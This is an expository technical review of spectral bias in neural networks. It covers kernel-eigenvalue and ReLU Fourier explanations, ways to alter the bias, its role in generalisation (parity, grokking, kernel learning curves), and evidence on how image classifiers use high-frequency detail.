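In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens when some parts of the circle contain more training data than others. A region with more examples receives more corrections, so the density of the data, p, multiplies the kernel. For a density that is constant within each of several regions, they showed that every mode f satisfies

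f″ = −(p / πλ) f

Within each region, the solutions are waves with frequency ω = √(p/πλ), so λ = p/(πω²). The learning time is proportional to 1/λ, and therefore to ω²/p. If one region has four times the density of another, the network learns waves of twice the frequency there in the same time.

Basri and colleagues proved that fitting a pure sine wave of frequency κ around the whole circle takes time of order κ²/p\*, where p\* is the data density in the sparsest region. The waves in that region converge last. Their experiments suggest that the time in D dimensions is of order κ^D/p\*. The modes of a ten-layer network's kernel also had the predicted local frequencies.

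This makes early stopping less effective than results on evenly spaced data suggest. In one of their examples, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow component well in the sparse half of the data, but by then it had already fitted most of the fast component in the dense half. If the fast component were noise, no single stopping time would have kept the signal and excluded the noise in both halves.

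These exact formulas require the data density to be constant within regions, but most real datasets are highly clustered, according to *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022). Cao and colleagues tested three uneven distributions in ten dimensions, including a mixture of clusters, and the networks still learned low-degree harmonics faster. For photographs, the modes depend on the dataset and have no simple formula, so one can also describe spectral bias as a preference for the dataset's principal modes.

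### An argument from the shape of ReLU networks

Rahaman and colleagues gave another explanation, which does not assume a constant kernel. A ReLU network is a continuous, piecewise-linear function, so with one input its graph is made of straight segments joined at corners. The second derivative is zero along each segment and has a spike at each corner, proportional to the change in slope. A spike has equal strength at all frequencies, and differentiating twice multiplies a wave of frequency k by k² (ignoring constants). The strength of frequency k in the network's function is therefore at most the sum of the sizes of the slope changes, divided by k².

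Their theorem extends this to d input dimensions, where the network is linear within regions that have flat boundaries. The network's Fourier transform falls with frequency k as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but only as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries. The number of regions and the network's steepest slope limit the transform's overall magnitude, and the sizes of the weights in each layer limit the slope.

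A high-frequency wave has steeper slopes than a low-frequency wave of the same amplitude. A sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and 5 cycles per unit has a maximum slope of 2π × 5, or about 31, while one with 50 cycles per unit has a maximum slope of about 314. Networks usually start with small weights, which gradient descent increases gradually, so they can produce the low-frequency wave long before the high-frequency one. This argument assumes that the target is steeper than the initial network. That would explain why Xu and colleagues found the usual order hard to see when they started with large weights, which already give the network steep slopes.

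Rahaman and colleagues also considered how quickly the strength of each frequency can change. As the frequency k rises, the derivative of a wave's strength with respect to a weight can fall more slowly than the strength itself, but by at most one power of k. If the strength falls as 1/k², its speed of change is at most of order 1/k.

This argument applies to ReLU networks of any width and depth, but it gives only upper limits, so we can't use it to predict how long a network will take to learn a particular wave, or to prove that the network will learn frequency 5 before frequency 10. The kernel theory gives such predictions but requires stronger assumptions.

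Wang and Gu (2026) point out in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* that the two explanations are closely related. The kernel's response at frequency k is the sum of the squared derivatives of that wave's strength with respect to each weight. In one dimension, a derivative that falls as 1/k gives a response that falls as 1/k², which is also how the eigenvalues fall on the circle.

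How quickly the response falls with frequency k depends on which layer is trained. A small change in a first-layer weight changes the output by a function with a jump, whose Fourier transform falls as 1/k. A small change in an output weight changes the output by a multiple of a ReLU, which has a corner but no jump, so its transform falls as 1/k². The response is the square of the transform, so it falls as 1/k² for the first layer and 1/k⁴ for the second. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (Macià and Nakamura, 2026) proves the 1/k⁴ result for a one-dimensional model that trains only the output weights and an added straight line. After n steps, the model has learned frequencies up to roughly n^(1/4), so reaching twice the frequency takes 16 times as many steps.

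### How activation functions and gates change the bias

If the eigenvalues determine the order of learning, changing them should change the order. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* by comparing the ReLU with the hat function, a triangular bump that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

Their theory covers a one-dimensional network with n evenly spaced units in which only the output weights change. With ReLU, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴, which is on the order of 100 million for 100 units. With hat functions whose width matches the spacing of the units, the ratio stays bounded as n grows.

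Two ReLUs with neighbouring corners have almost the same graph over most of the interval, which makes the small difference between them hard to use in training. Two hats overlap only if they are close, so each output weight controls its own short stretch of the function. A ReLU network can also represent a hat, as ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), but gradient descent takes longer to find the right combination.

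Hong and colleagues then trained all the weights of networks with 8,000 hidden units to fit sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). The tanh and ReLU networks learned the low frequencies first, while the hat network showed no such order. However, the hat network's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the other two. Larger initial weights can weaken spectral bias on their own, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the activation function. The eigenvalue calculation is stronger evidence that the activation function affects spectral bias.

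A localised activation function is not enough to remove the bias. Macià and Nakamura propose e^(−|x|), a peak that decays quickly on both sides, and prove that a network using it also learns frequencies only up to about n^(1/4) after n steps. The peak's width is fixed, so waves with a much shorter wavelength still mostly cancel across it. In the theory of Hong and colleagues, the hats instead become narrower as the number of units increases, staying about as narrow as the finest detail the network can represent.

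Gated architectures use the same idea while keeping the ReLU. In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean (2026) multiplies each ReLU by a hat-shaped weight, or gate, that is zero outside a short interval. The gates overlap and add up to 1 everywhere. For ordinary regression with squared error, gating reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds from 190,000 to 4.5 in models of the same size. The improvement persisted when Dolean trained the hidden layer too.

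Gating had a different effect when the loss measured errors in the function's derivative. The model learned high frequencies first, and the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds still grew with the square of the model's size. This loss weights errors at frequency k by k², which partly offsets the tendency of a model without gates to learn low frequencies first. Gating removes most of that tendency, so the extra weight favours high frequencies.

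The Jacobi method, described earlier, removes high-frequency errors first for the same reason. It also adjusts local values to solve an equation that involves derivatives. Spectral bias therefore depends on the combination of model, loss and training method.

### Changing the inputs or the optimiser

A designer can also change the network's inputs. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) replace each input with sines and cosines of it. If these include sin(2π · 10x), the network can produce a wave with 10 cycles per unit of x using a linear function of that sine, even though the wave varies rapidly with x.

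The encoding makes the kernel K depend only on the difference between two inputs, and the choice of sines and cosines determines how narrow K is. When K is narrower, training on one point affects its neighbours less, and the eigenvalues fall more slowly with frequency. Tancik and colleagues found that the encoding greatly improved results on low-dimensional tasks in vision and graphics.

In some of these tasks, a network stores an image by mapping each point's coordinates to its colour. The network's function is then the image itself, so spatial frequency and function frequency are the same, and spectral bias directly blurs the picture. An image classifier takes all the pixels at once, so the two kinds of frequency differ, and the success of Fourier features in storing images does not show that a classifier has difficulty reading fine detail.

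The optimiser can compensate for small eigenvalues without changing them. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, study methods that use estimates of the loss's curvature to take larger steps in directions where the network learns slowly. In the NTK regime, one such method, Levenberg–Marquardt, changes a mode's learning speed from λ to λ/(λ + μ), where μ is a positive constant. In the earlier example with λₖ = 1/k², setting μ to the eigenvalue at k = 50 reduces the time needed to cut the error to 1% from 460 units to 4.8 at k = 10, and from 11,500 to 9.2 at k = 50. At k = 1, the time remains about 4.6 units.

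Setting μ to zero gives the Gauss–Newton method, which learns all modes at the same speed except those with eigenvalues too small to compute with reliably. Each step of either method takes much more computation than a step of gradient descent because it requires solving a large system of equations.

Jiang and colleagues explain that Adam does not account for interactions between weights, so the slow modes, which involve many weights at once, remain relatively slow. This plausibly explains why networks trained with Adam still show spectral bias. They also found that removing the bias can reduce test accuracy. On MNIST, the Levenberg–Marquardt method reached a lower final test accuracy than ordinary gradient-based methods, although switching to one of those methods partway through training restored the accuracy.

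### Limits of the theory

The proofs require networks much wider than real ones. A theorem that Basri and colleagues used in 2019 requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of training examples. Their experiments used roughly 1,000 examples, which would require about 10²¹ units before counting other factors. Their shallow networks had 4,000. Later proofs require far less width. In one that Cao and colleagues cite, the required width grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples, under assumptions about the target.

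Another difficulty is that real networks learn new features, so their weights and kernels change substantially. Jiang and colleagues show that a mode's error still shrinks at a speed given by its current eigenvalue, but the modes and eigenvalues change during training, so a pattern that is slow to learn at the start may become fast later. Basri and colleagues noted in 2020 that fixed-kernel models still performed somewhat worse than ordinary networks, which suggests that these changes matter for accuracy.

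Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which raises a further problem. This loss depends on probabilities, which are not linear functions of the network's outputs. So even with a constant kernel, the errors in different modes affect one another instead of each decaying exponentially at its own rate.

Wang and Gu's 2026 work relaxes some of the theory's assumptions but not the most important one. It covers any model that adds up a fixed set of functions and trains only the amount of each. They separate two reasons why such a model may produce little of a high-frequency wave. It may be unable to represent the wave, which they call a lack of capacity, or it may be able to but learn slowly. For a target that is a single wave, the model's output at that frequency after t steps, relative to the target, is

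capacity × (1 − remaining error)

where the capacity is between 0 and 1, and the remaining error is the fraction of the attainable part that the model has yet to learn. A weak response at high frequency does not by itself reveal which factor is responsible.

In their experiments with twelve Legendre polynomials as the fixed functions and a one-dimensional target, the model's output relative to the target was on average 4.14 times as large at low frequencies as at high ones after 2,000 steps. The polynomials are orthonormal, so gradient descent approaches the best available value of every coefficient at the same speed. The gap must therefore come entirely from capacity, even though it looks like spectral bias in training. With sines and cosines as the fixed functions, the error fell at the same rate, 1% per step, at every represented frequency.

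Wang and Gu prove that, under certain conditions, the model's response relative to the target approaches zero at very high frequencies throughout training. This does not imply that the model always learns the lower of two frequencies first, which they prove only for pairs that satisfy further conditions on the eigenvalues.

The proofs by Macià and Nakamura, Dolean, and Wang and Gu do not need infinitely wide networks, but all of them keep the features fixed. Earlier results by Luo and colleagues, as described by Wang and Gu, go beyond fixed features. They limit how much high frequencies contribute to the change in the loss at different stages of training, provided the functions are smooth enough and the weights stay bounded. They do not establish how long a network needs to learn a given frequency. According to Jiang and colleagues, convergence in networks that learn their own features remains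 largely an open question. The evidence that such networks usually learn low frequencies first is still mainly experimental.

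## Does this preference explain why networks generalise?

Spectral bias partly explains why networks generalise, meaning that they give correct answers on inputs outside the training set. The explanation holds only when the correct answers vary slowly with the input and the new inputs resemble the training data.

Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels. For any training set, many functions give the right output on every example but differ elsewhere. Xu and colleagues (2019) explain why training still tends to find one that generalises. Gradient descent favours functions with most of their power at low frequencies, and the function that assigns real labels also has most of its power there, so the two tend to agree on new inputs.

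Researchers can test the claim about gradient descent by training networks, but the claim about labels is about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on how networks behave. Belis and colleagues note that producing new strings of bits from examples is impossible without further assumptions, and that an implicit assumption in many models for real problems is that the truth is smooth. This assumption fails in many physics problems. Turbulent flows and high-frequency light waves, for example, combine a wide range of frequencies, and in their 2025 review, Xu and colleagues treat spectral bias in such problems as a defect to overcome.

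### How the order of learning affects the final function

The order in which a network fits frequencies matters even when it trains until it fits every example, as networks often do. Errors on the training examples drive all the learning, so once the low frequencies have removed those errors, nothing pushes the network towards higher ones.

At eight evenly spaced points around a circle, starting at θ = 0, cos θ and cos 7θ have the same values, so both functions give identical training data. This is called aliasing, and it happens when samples are too sparse to tell a fast wave from a slow one. Suppose a very wide network starts with an output of zero, and its kernel has eigenvalues of 1/k² for frequency k. The same errors drive both waves, and each grows in proportion to its eigenvalue, so the cos θ part of the output is always 49 times as large as the cos 7θ part. When the training error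 reaches zero, the output is close to cos θ everywhere. The network has then generalised well from eight examples if the true function is cos θ, but if it is cos 7θ, the network is wrong almost everywhere outside the training points.

*Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting* (2021) models the training of a wide network. Of the functions that fit the data, training ends at the one with the smallest penalty, and high frequencies are penalised more. This holds however many weights the network has, which would explain why very large networks need not overfit. The model also predicts that a network will probably overfit a high-frequency target.

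### The parity function

The standard example of such a target is the parity function. It takes a list of inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs their product. Flipping any one input flips the output, so the nearest neighbours of every point have the opposite label.

Xu and colleagues trained a network to compute parity using 200 of the 1,024 possible lists of ten inputs. Over all 1,024 lists, its output differed from parity at almost every frequency. They attribute the failure to aliasing. In the full set, the labels +1 and −1 balance exactly, so their average (the zero-frequency component) is zero. In a random sample of 200, the average is typically about 0.06 away from zero. Similar accidental patterns appear at other low frequencies, and the network fits them first. Low frequencies alone may be enough to fit the training labels, because there are 386 different products of four or fewer inputs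 (counting the constant), and a weighted sum of these can usually match any 200 labels.

Xu and colleagues found much less aliasing on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose labels are mostly low-frequency. Along the direction they plotted for each dataset, the training set had nearly the same low-frequency content as the full dataset, and the trained networks reproduced it. However, the CIFAR-10 network was 98% accurate on its training images but only 72% accurate on test images, even though it matched the main low frequencies.

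*On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization* (2020) proves an upper limit on a network's error on new data. This limit is large if the target function has strong high frequencies, and the paper uses it to explain why networks fail on parity. *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* (2019) applies an earlier version of the limit to random labels, which also have strong high frequencies. But a high upper limit allows a large error without guaranteeing one, so the theorem alone cannot explain why networks fail.

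Networks do not always fail on this task. Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, trained a two-layer ReLU network on half of the 1,024 lists. The test loss rose at first, as the network fitted the false low frequencies. With further training those components shrank, and the network eventually classified all the remaining lists correctly. Researchers use the term grokking for cases like this, where a network fits its training data well before it succeeds on new data. When the network was trained on a smaller share of the lists, the improvement came later.

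Products of up to five inputs could usually have matched the labels of those 512 training lists, so the network did not have to find parity to fit them. In the circle example, where the kernel is fixed, training never replaces the false slow wave with the true fast one. The network's recovery on parity therefore suggests that its features changed during training, which the simple low-frequency argument does not cover.

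The choice of samples matters as well as the target. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to fit sin(6x) from 65 points, 30 of which they placed where sin(6x) nearly coincides with sin(x) or sin(3x). The output resembled sin(x) at first, and sin(6x) only much later. With 65 evenly spaced points, the test loss no longer lagged behind the training loss.

### Changing the preference itself

A more direct test of the claim about the learner is to weaken the low-frequency preference and see whether generalisation gets worse. Zhou and colleagues did this with 1,000 MNIST digits. With ordinary initial weights, training and test accuracy rose together. With initial weights eight times as large, the low-frequency preference disappeared, and training accuracy rose quickly while test accuracy hardly improved until much later.

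Jiang and colleagues found lower MNIST accuracy with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which evens out learning speeds. This result and the one with large initial weights both support the explanation, but neither isolates the effect of frequency. Large initial weights also give the network a large, arbitrary output that training has to cancel, and Levenberg–Marquardt changes every training step. MNIST is an easy dataset whose labels are mostly low-frequency, so it is where we would most expect a low-frequency preference to help.

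### How many examples each mode needs

The kernel theory makes the argument quantitative. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the average error on new data for each mode as the training set grows. Their results describe kernel regression, which gives the same function as training an infinitely wide network to completion. In the notation of their follow-up paper, the model learns on average this fraction of a mode's coefficient from P examples:

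Pη / (Pη + κ)

Here η is the mode's eigenvalue, and κ is a positive number that depends on the size of the training set and on all the eigenvalues but is the same for every mode. If P = 900 and κ = 1, the model learns 90% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.01, but only about 8% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. More training steps would not help, because the formula describes a model that has finished training. A mode with a small eigenvalue therefore needs more examples as well as more training time.

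On a high-dimensional sphere, the model starts to learn the harmonics of a given degree when the number of examples approaches the number of those harmonics. With 30 input dimensions, there are 30 harmonics of degree 1, 464 of degree 2 and about 40,000 of degree 4. Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on targets made of a single degree, and its errors closely matched the theory. The errors of a four-layer network with 500 units per layer also matched closely, and that network did not learn the degree-4 target at all with the numbers of examples they tried.

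The theory also gives a way to measure how well a task suits a model, which Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) call task-model alignment in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*. They rank the modes by eigenvalue and calculate the share of the target's power in the top one, the top two, and so on. If one target always has a larger share than another on the same inputs, its error relative to its total power is lower for every size of training set.

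Researchers compared two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for both, but the labels for 0s and 1s had more of their power in the top modes, and the error on that task fell faster. They found a similar contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the eigenvalues were also similar but the MNIST labels were more concentrated in the top modes. The learner was the same in each comparison, so the difference in difficulty came from the data and their labels.

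More training data does not always reduce error. When Canatar and colleagues added noise to the labels, the error on both datasets rose to a peak as the training set grew, then fell again. Parts of the target that the kernel cannot represent have the same effect as noise.

This theory is the strongest support for the generalisation argument, because it predicts whole error curves and the experiments match them closely. But it does not explain why the labels align with the modes. For MNIST, Bordelon and colleagues calculated the modes and the target's power in them from 8,000 labelled digits, including those they used for testing. The calculation shows why a task is easy once all the labels are known, but not why the labels of handwritten digits have most of their power in a few modes. It also assumes a fixed kernel and squared error, so it shares the limits of the kernel theory described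 earlier.

### Function frequency in trained image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured function frequency in ordinary classifiers, using two methods. In the first, they added a wave to the CIFAR-10 training labels. For each image X, a number S(X) between 0 and 1 is the share of the label's probability that they spread evenly over all ten classes. If S(X) = 0.5, the correct class gets 0.55 and each of the others gets 0.05. S was usually a sine wave in the image's ℓ2 norm, with a frequency they chose. They trained a new network for each frequency and compared its loss on clean validation labels with its loss on validation labels that contained the same wave. A network that has learned the wave has a lower loss on the labels with the wave.

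All six CIFAR-10 networks fitted low-frequency waves more readily than high-frequency ones, learning the lowest almost immediately and failing to learn the highest within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made networks learn high frequencies later.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues adapted this method to connect function frequency with spatial frequency. They made S vary with the strength of one striped pattern in the image, keeping the function frequency of S fixed. The networks fitted the wave most readily when the stripes had a low, but not zero, spatial frequency. The researchers suggest that photographs may vary more along these directions, that fine detail in photographs may be weaker, or that convolutional networks may have a built-in preference. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

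The second method tracks a network's output as one image gradually blends into another. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 from each of the 45 pairs of classes. For ImageNet, they used 50 pairs from each class and 1,000 pairs from different classes. They calculated how much of the output's Fourier strength was above a fixed frequency.

As training on CIFAR-10 continued, the output varied more rapidly between images of different classes but more slowly between images of the same class. Among the six networks, whose test accuracy ranged from 89.4% to 95.8%, the more accurate ones tended to have higher frequencies between classes and lower frequencies within them. The gap between these frequencies also widened with more training images, better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and self-distillation, in which a second network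 of the same design learns from the first one's outputs. In one form of augmentation, which blends pairs of training images, mild blending widened the gap but strong blending narrowed it and reduced accuracy.

The ImageNet results, from ten networks, were less uniform. The gap between the two kinds of path widened during training in all ten, but frequencies within classes fell in some networks, such as the ResNets, and rose in others, such as the CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. ResNet50 also had higher frequencies within classes whose images were more varied.

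These results complicate the claim that smoother functions generalise better, because the useful kind of smoothness is local, among images that share a label. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 pattern as higher frequencies overall but lower ones near examples of each class. A classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a truck and a frog, and an abrupt change contains high frequencies. An ideal classifier might be almost constant within each class and change sharply at the boundary. Smoothing it everywhere would blur the boundary and could make the classifier less accurate.

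On these paths within classes, the CIFAR-10 networks became smoother as they trained. This also differs from the simple account of training, in which a network starts with slow variation and gradually adds faster variation.

The evidence is a correlation, though, and rising confidence may explain part of it. As a network becomes more confident, its probabilities move closer to 0 or 1, so they change more steeply between classes even if the boundary stays in the same place. Blending two photographs also produces double exposures unlike ordinary images, so the paths partly measure how a network responds to unnatural inputs.

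### When a simple rule is the wrong one

A function can be smooth, fit the training data and succeed on new examples while relying on the wrong information. Yin and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with a version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel encodes the label. Networks trained on these images perform poorly on images without the pixel. They describe this result as a case where Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, can fail.

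Spectral bias does not prevent a network from relying on fragile image features. Suppose each class has its own marker pixel, bright only in images of that class. A network can then use the brightness of that pixel as the score for the class. This rule is linear, so it has a very low function frequency, although a single bright pixel contains every spatial frequency equally. Recognising the shape of a handwritten digit requires a more complicated function, so a preference for low function frequencies could favour the marker pixel over the digit's shape.

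The network would still generalise in the usual sense, because it would label new images correctly if they contained the marker pixel. Researchers usually measure generalisation on test images from the same source as the training images, and the kernel theory defines its error in the same way. Good accuracy under changed conditions is a separate property. Images without the marker pixel lie in a region where the training data did little to constrain the network's output, so a low error on the original kind of image does not guarantee a low error on them.

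Natural images contain many patterns that predict the label, including colours, local textures and faint high-frequency detail. Training for accuracy alone does not favour the patterns that will still predict the label when conditions change. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps the simplest explanation for why classifiers fail under such changes.

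## Do image classifiers use high-frequency detail that people overlook?

Image classifiers use fine detail that people tend to overlook, although most depend more on coarse content. In this section, "frequency" means spatial frequency unless noted otherwise.

The evidence concerns three separate claims: that fine detail contains information about the label, that a network can learn to classify from that detail, and that a network trained on ordinary images depends on it. The third claim does not follow from the first two, because a network might not use fine detail if coarse content is enough to predict the label. The images used for training and testing determine which claim an experiment supports.

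| Training images | Test images | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass | High-pass | Whether fine detail predicts the label and a network can learn to use it |
| Ordinary | Low-pass | Whether an ordinary network depends on fine detail |
| Ordinary | High-pass | Whether an ordinary network can classify from fine detail alone |
| High-pass | Ordinary | Whether a rule learned from fine detail still works when coarse content returns |

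### Fine detail alone can predict the label

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely high-pass filtered images that people could barely see without rescaling. The networks reached over 50% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With severe low-pass filtering, accuracy was above 30%. A milder low-pass filter, which kept frequencies up to 22 cycles per image along each axis (4% of the coefficients), gave 70.8%, compared with 76.2% for a network trained and tested on ordinary images.

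Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) divided the spectrum more finely in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, from scratch on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only one frequency band, 15 cycles per image wide, and tested it on images filtered the same way. Accuracy was between 52.8% and 59.8% for each of the eight bands from 0 to 120 cycles, compared with 73.2% for the full spectrum.

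The bands must largely contain the same information, since the network can label more than half the images from any one of them. Classes that were easy to recognise in one band also tended to be easy in the others. The network did almost as well with the band from 90 to 105 cycles (56.2%) as with the band from 15 to 30 (59.3%), even though the finer band has less than a quarter of the power on an exact 1/f² spectrum. But the finer band also contains more than four times as many waves.

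These results show that fine detail predicts labels and that networks can learn to use it. The networks may still have used shape, because an object's outline also has power at high frequencies. Both groups judged by eye how well people could recognise the filtered images, without measuring it. The masking experiments in the next section tested human observers.

### Ordinary networks do worse without it

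Jo and Bengio tested whether networks depend on the fine detail in ordinary images. They used three versions of CIFAR-10: the original images, low-pass images (with the radius of 11 described earlier), and randomly filtered images. The random filter removed each wave with a probability of 10%, and it removed the same waves from every image. They trained a 200-layer residual network on each version and another on all three together, then measured each network's error on every version of the test set.

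| Trained on | Error on ordinary images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass images | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered images | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% |

The ordinary 200-layer network made more than four times as many errors on low-pass images as on unfiltered ones, even though people could still recognise the objects. Its error rate rose by 18.15 points. The rise was 20.21 points for a 92-layer network, so more than doubling the depth reduced the gap by only about two points. The largest gap between test sets, 28.29 points, came from the network trained on randomly filtered images, so it does not measure an ordinary network's dependence on fine detail. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the 200-layer network's error rose only from 1.88% to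 8.31%, although that filter kept just 6% of the coefficients.

A network can classify CIFAR-10 well without the detail that low-pass filtering removes. The network trained on low-pass images had an error of 6.35% on ordinary images, only about one percentage point higher than the network trained on ordinary images. Training on all three versions of the images reduced the gap to 1.88 points with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

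Jo and Bengio take their results as evidence that networks learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. They doubt that training on all three versions of the images fixes this, and think it more likely that the network becomes superficially robust to those particular filters. The results support a narrower conclusion. The ordinary network still labelled about 77% of the low-pass images correctly, so much of what it had learned did not depend on the highest frequencies.

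Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet, at many cutoffs and in both directions. They compared an ordinary network's performance on filtered images with that of networks trained from scratch on images filtered the same way.

| Waves kept (cycles per image) | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy of a network trained with the same filter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2% | – |
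| Up to 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Up to 45 | 53.1% | 70.6% |
| Up to 25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| Above 10 | 39.4% | 72.1% |
| Above 25 | 4.3% | 70.6% |
| Above 45 | 0.8% | 68.1% |

The ordinary network lost 20 points of accuracy without the waves above 45 cycles, so it depended on them. But those waves alone were almost useless to it, though a specially trained network reached 68.1% using only them. Ordinary training therefore produces a network that uses fine detail together with coarse content and relies more on the coarse content.

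Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in nine ordinary networks, including vision transformers. Accuracy rose gradually as they added fine detail to a blurred image, but collapsed when they removed coarse waves from a full image. The importance of fine detail also varied by class. One network exceeded 70% accuracy in 115 of the 1,000 classes using only waves up to 30 cycles.

Networks seem to need fine detail to tell some other classes apart from similar ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave two networks low-pass pictures of several kinds of spider, the networks labelled them all as the same kind, then switched to the correct labels as the researchers restored higher frequencies. They conclude that fine detail decides the answer when it conflicts with coarse content, though their evidence is a few example images. Using fine detail here is not obviously a fault, since a person might also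 need a sharp picture to tell two spiders apart.

### Why a network trained on fine detail can fail on ordinary images

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported results that seem to conflict with one another and with those of Yin and colleagues. They split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 cycles per image and tested ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network trained on ordinary images. They show eight test images for which the network classified the high-frequency part correctly, although people can barely see it. It misclassified the low-frequency part of the same images, which looks almost the same as the original.

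These examples show that an ordinary network can classify some images from fine detail alone. But Wang, Wu and colleagues selected them to illustrate the point, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how common such images are. The researchers found far fewer examples when they split images by truncated singular value decomposition instead, and they infer that the useful high-frequency signal is more than random noise.

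They also trained new networks on only one part of each image and tested them on ordinary images.

| Radius of the split | Trained on the low-frequency part | Trained on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

The network that scored 9.97%, which is no better than chance with ten classes, still classified 97.97% of its own high-pass training images correctly. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the link between labels and low frequencies generalises much better than the link between labels and high frequencies.

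The experiment does not test whether fine detail predicts the label, because the training and test images differ. Yin and colleagues used the same filter for both. The CIFAR-10 cutoff of 12 cycles in a 32-pixel image is 0.375 cycles per pixel, which corresponds to 84 cycles in a 224-pixel ImageNet image. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested a network on ImageNet images with only the waves above 85 cycles, and it reached 62.5% accuracy. The comparison is not exact, because ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels, but it suggests that the difference between training and test images is a likely cause of the failure on CIFAR-10. The 97.97% training accuracy does not show whether fine detail predicts the label, because networks can memorise their training images.

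A simple linear example shows how the mismatch can cause failure. Suppose a network computes the score a × (fine signal) + b × (coarse signal). In high-pass training images the coarse signal is zero, so gradient descent leaves b at its random starting value. In an ordinary image, the coarse signal might have ten times the amplitude of the fine one, so the random b term can outweigh the learned a term.

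The opposite mismatch, training on low-pass images and testing on ordinary ones, does less harm. The network also has an arbitrary response to the high-frequency waves missing from its training images, but those waves are weak in ordinary images. This helps explain why Jo and Bengio's low-pass network worked so well on ordinary images. It also means that testing on ordinary images favours networks trained on low frequencies.

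How much accuracy a network loses when trained without fine detail seems to depend on the training method. Wang, Wu and colleagues' ordinary network was 85.6% accurate, while their low-pass network with radius 12 was 75.16% accurate, a drop of about ten points. Jo and Bengio's low-pass network lost only about one point, even with a slightly harsher filter. They used a much deeper network and trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, which may explain the difference.

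### Shuffled labels and other training conditions

To study which frequencies a network learns first, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained one ResNet18 on the correct CIFAR-10 labels for 100 epochs. They trained another on shuffled labels for 300 epochs because it needed that long to reach a similar training accuracy. During training, they also measured each network's accuracy on low-pass versions of its training images.

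After one epoch, the network trained on correct labels classified about 40% of the images correctly at a radius of 4. The network trained on shuffled labels had learned almost nothing that worked at this radius. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that networks rely more on coarse content when it predicts the label, but not when shuffling destroys that link. They suggest this happens because people choose and label the images, which makes coarse content the most reliable guide to the label, so using it lowers the loss fastest.

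This supports the idea that the order in which networks learn spatial frequencies depends partly on the data. But the researchers tracked only low-pass images in this test, so it is weak evidence that the second network treated all frequencies equally. Fitting shuffled labels also requires a function that varies rapidly from image to image, so its output may change after almost any edit to an image, whichever spatial frequencies the edit affects.

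Wang, Wu and colleagues used the same filters to compare training methods. Larger batches made networks less sensitive to fine detail and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, but smaller batches gave higher accuracy. Blending pairs of training images (Mixup) left accuracy about the same but made the network pick up much more fine detail.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the average and spread of each batch, increased the use of both coarse and fine content. The researchers suggest that rescaling makes weak fine signals easier to learn alongside strong coarse ones. As evidence, they report that batch normalisation did not reliably improve accuracy when they trained on low-pass images, and that it helped less as the filter removed more fine detail. These comparisons rely on the shapes of training curves, so they provide only rough evidence.

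The first layer of a convolutional network controls how much fine detail reaches later layers. It convolves the image with small grids of weights, and each grid multiplies every frequency in the image by the strength of that frequency in the grid. A smooth grid, in which neighbouring weights are similar, therefore passes on little fine detail. Wang, Wu and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer grids than ordinary ones, so they tried smoothing an ordinary network's grids after training by adding to each weight its eight neighbours.

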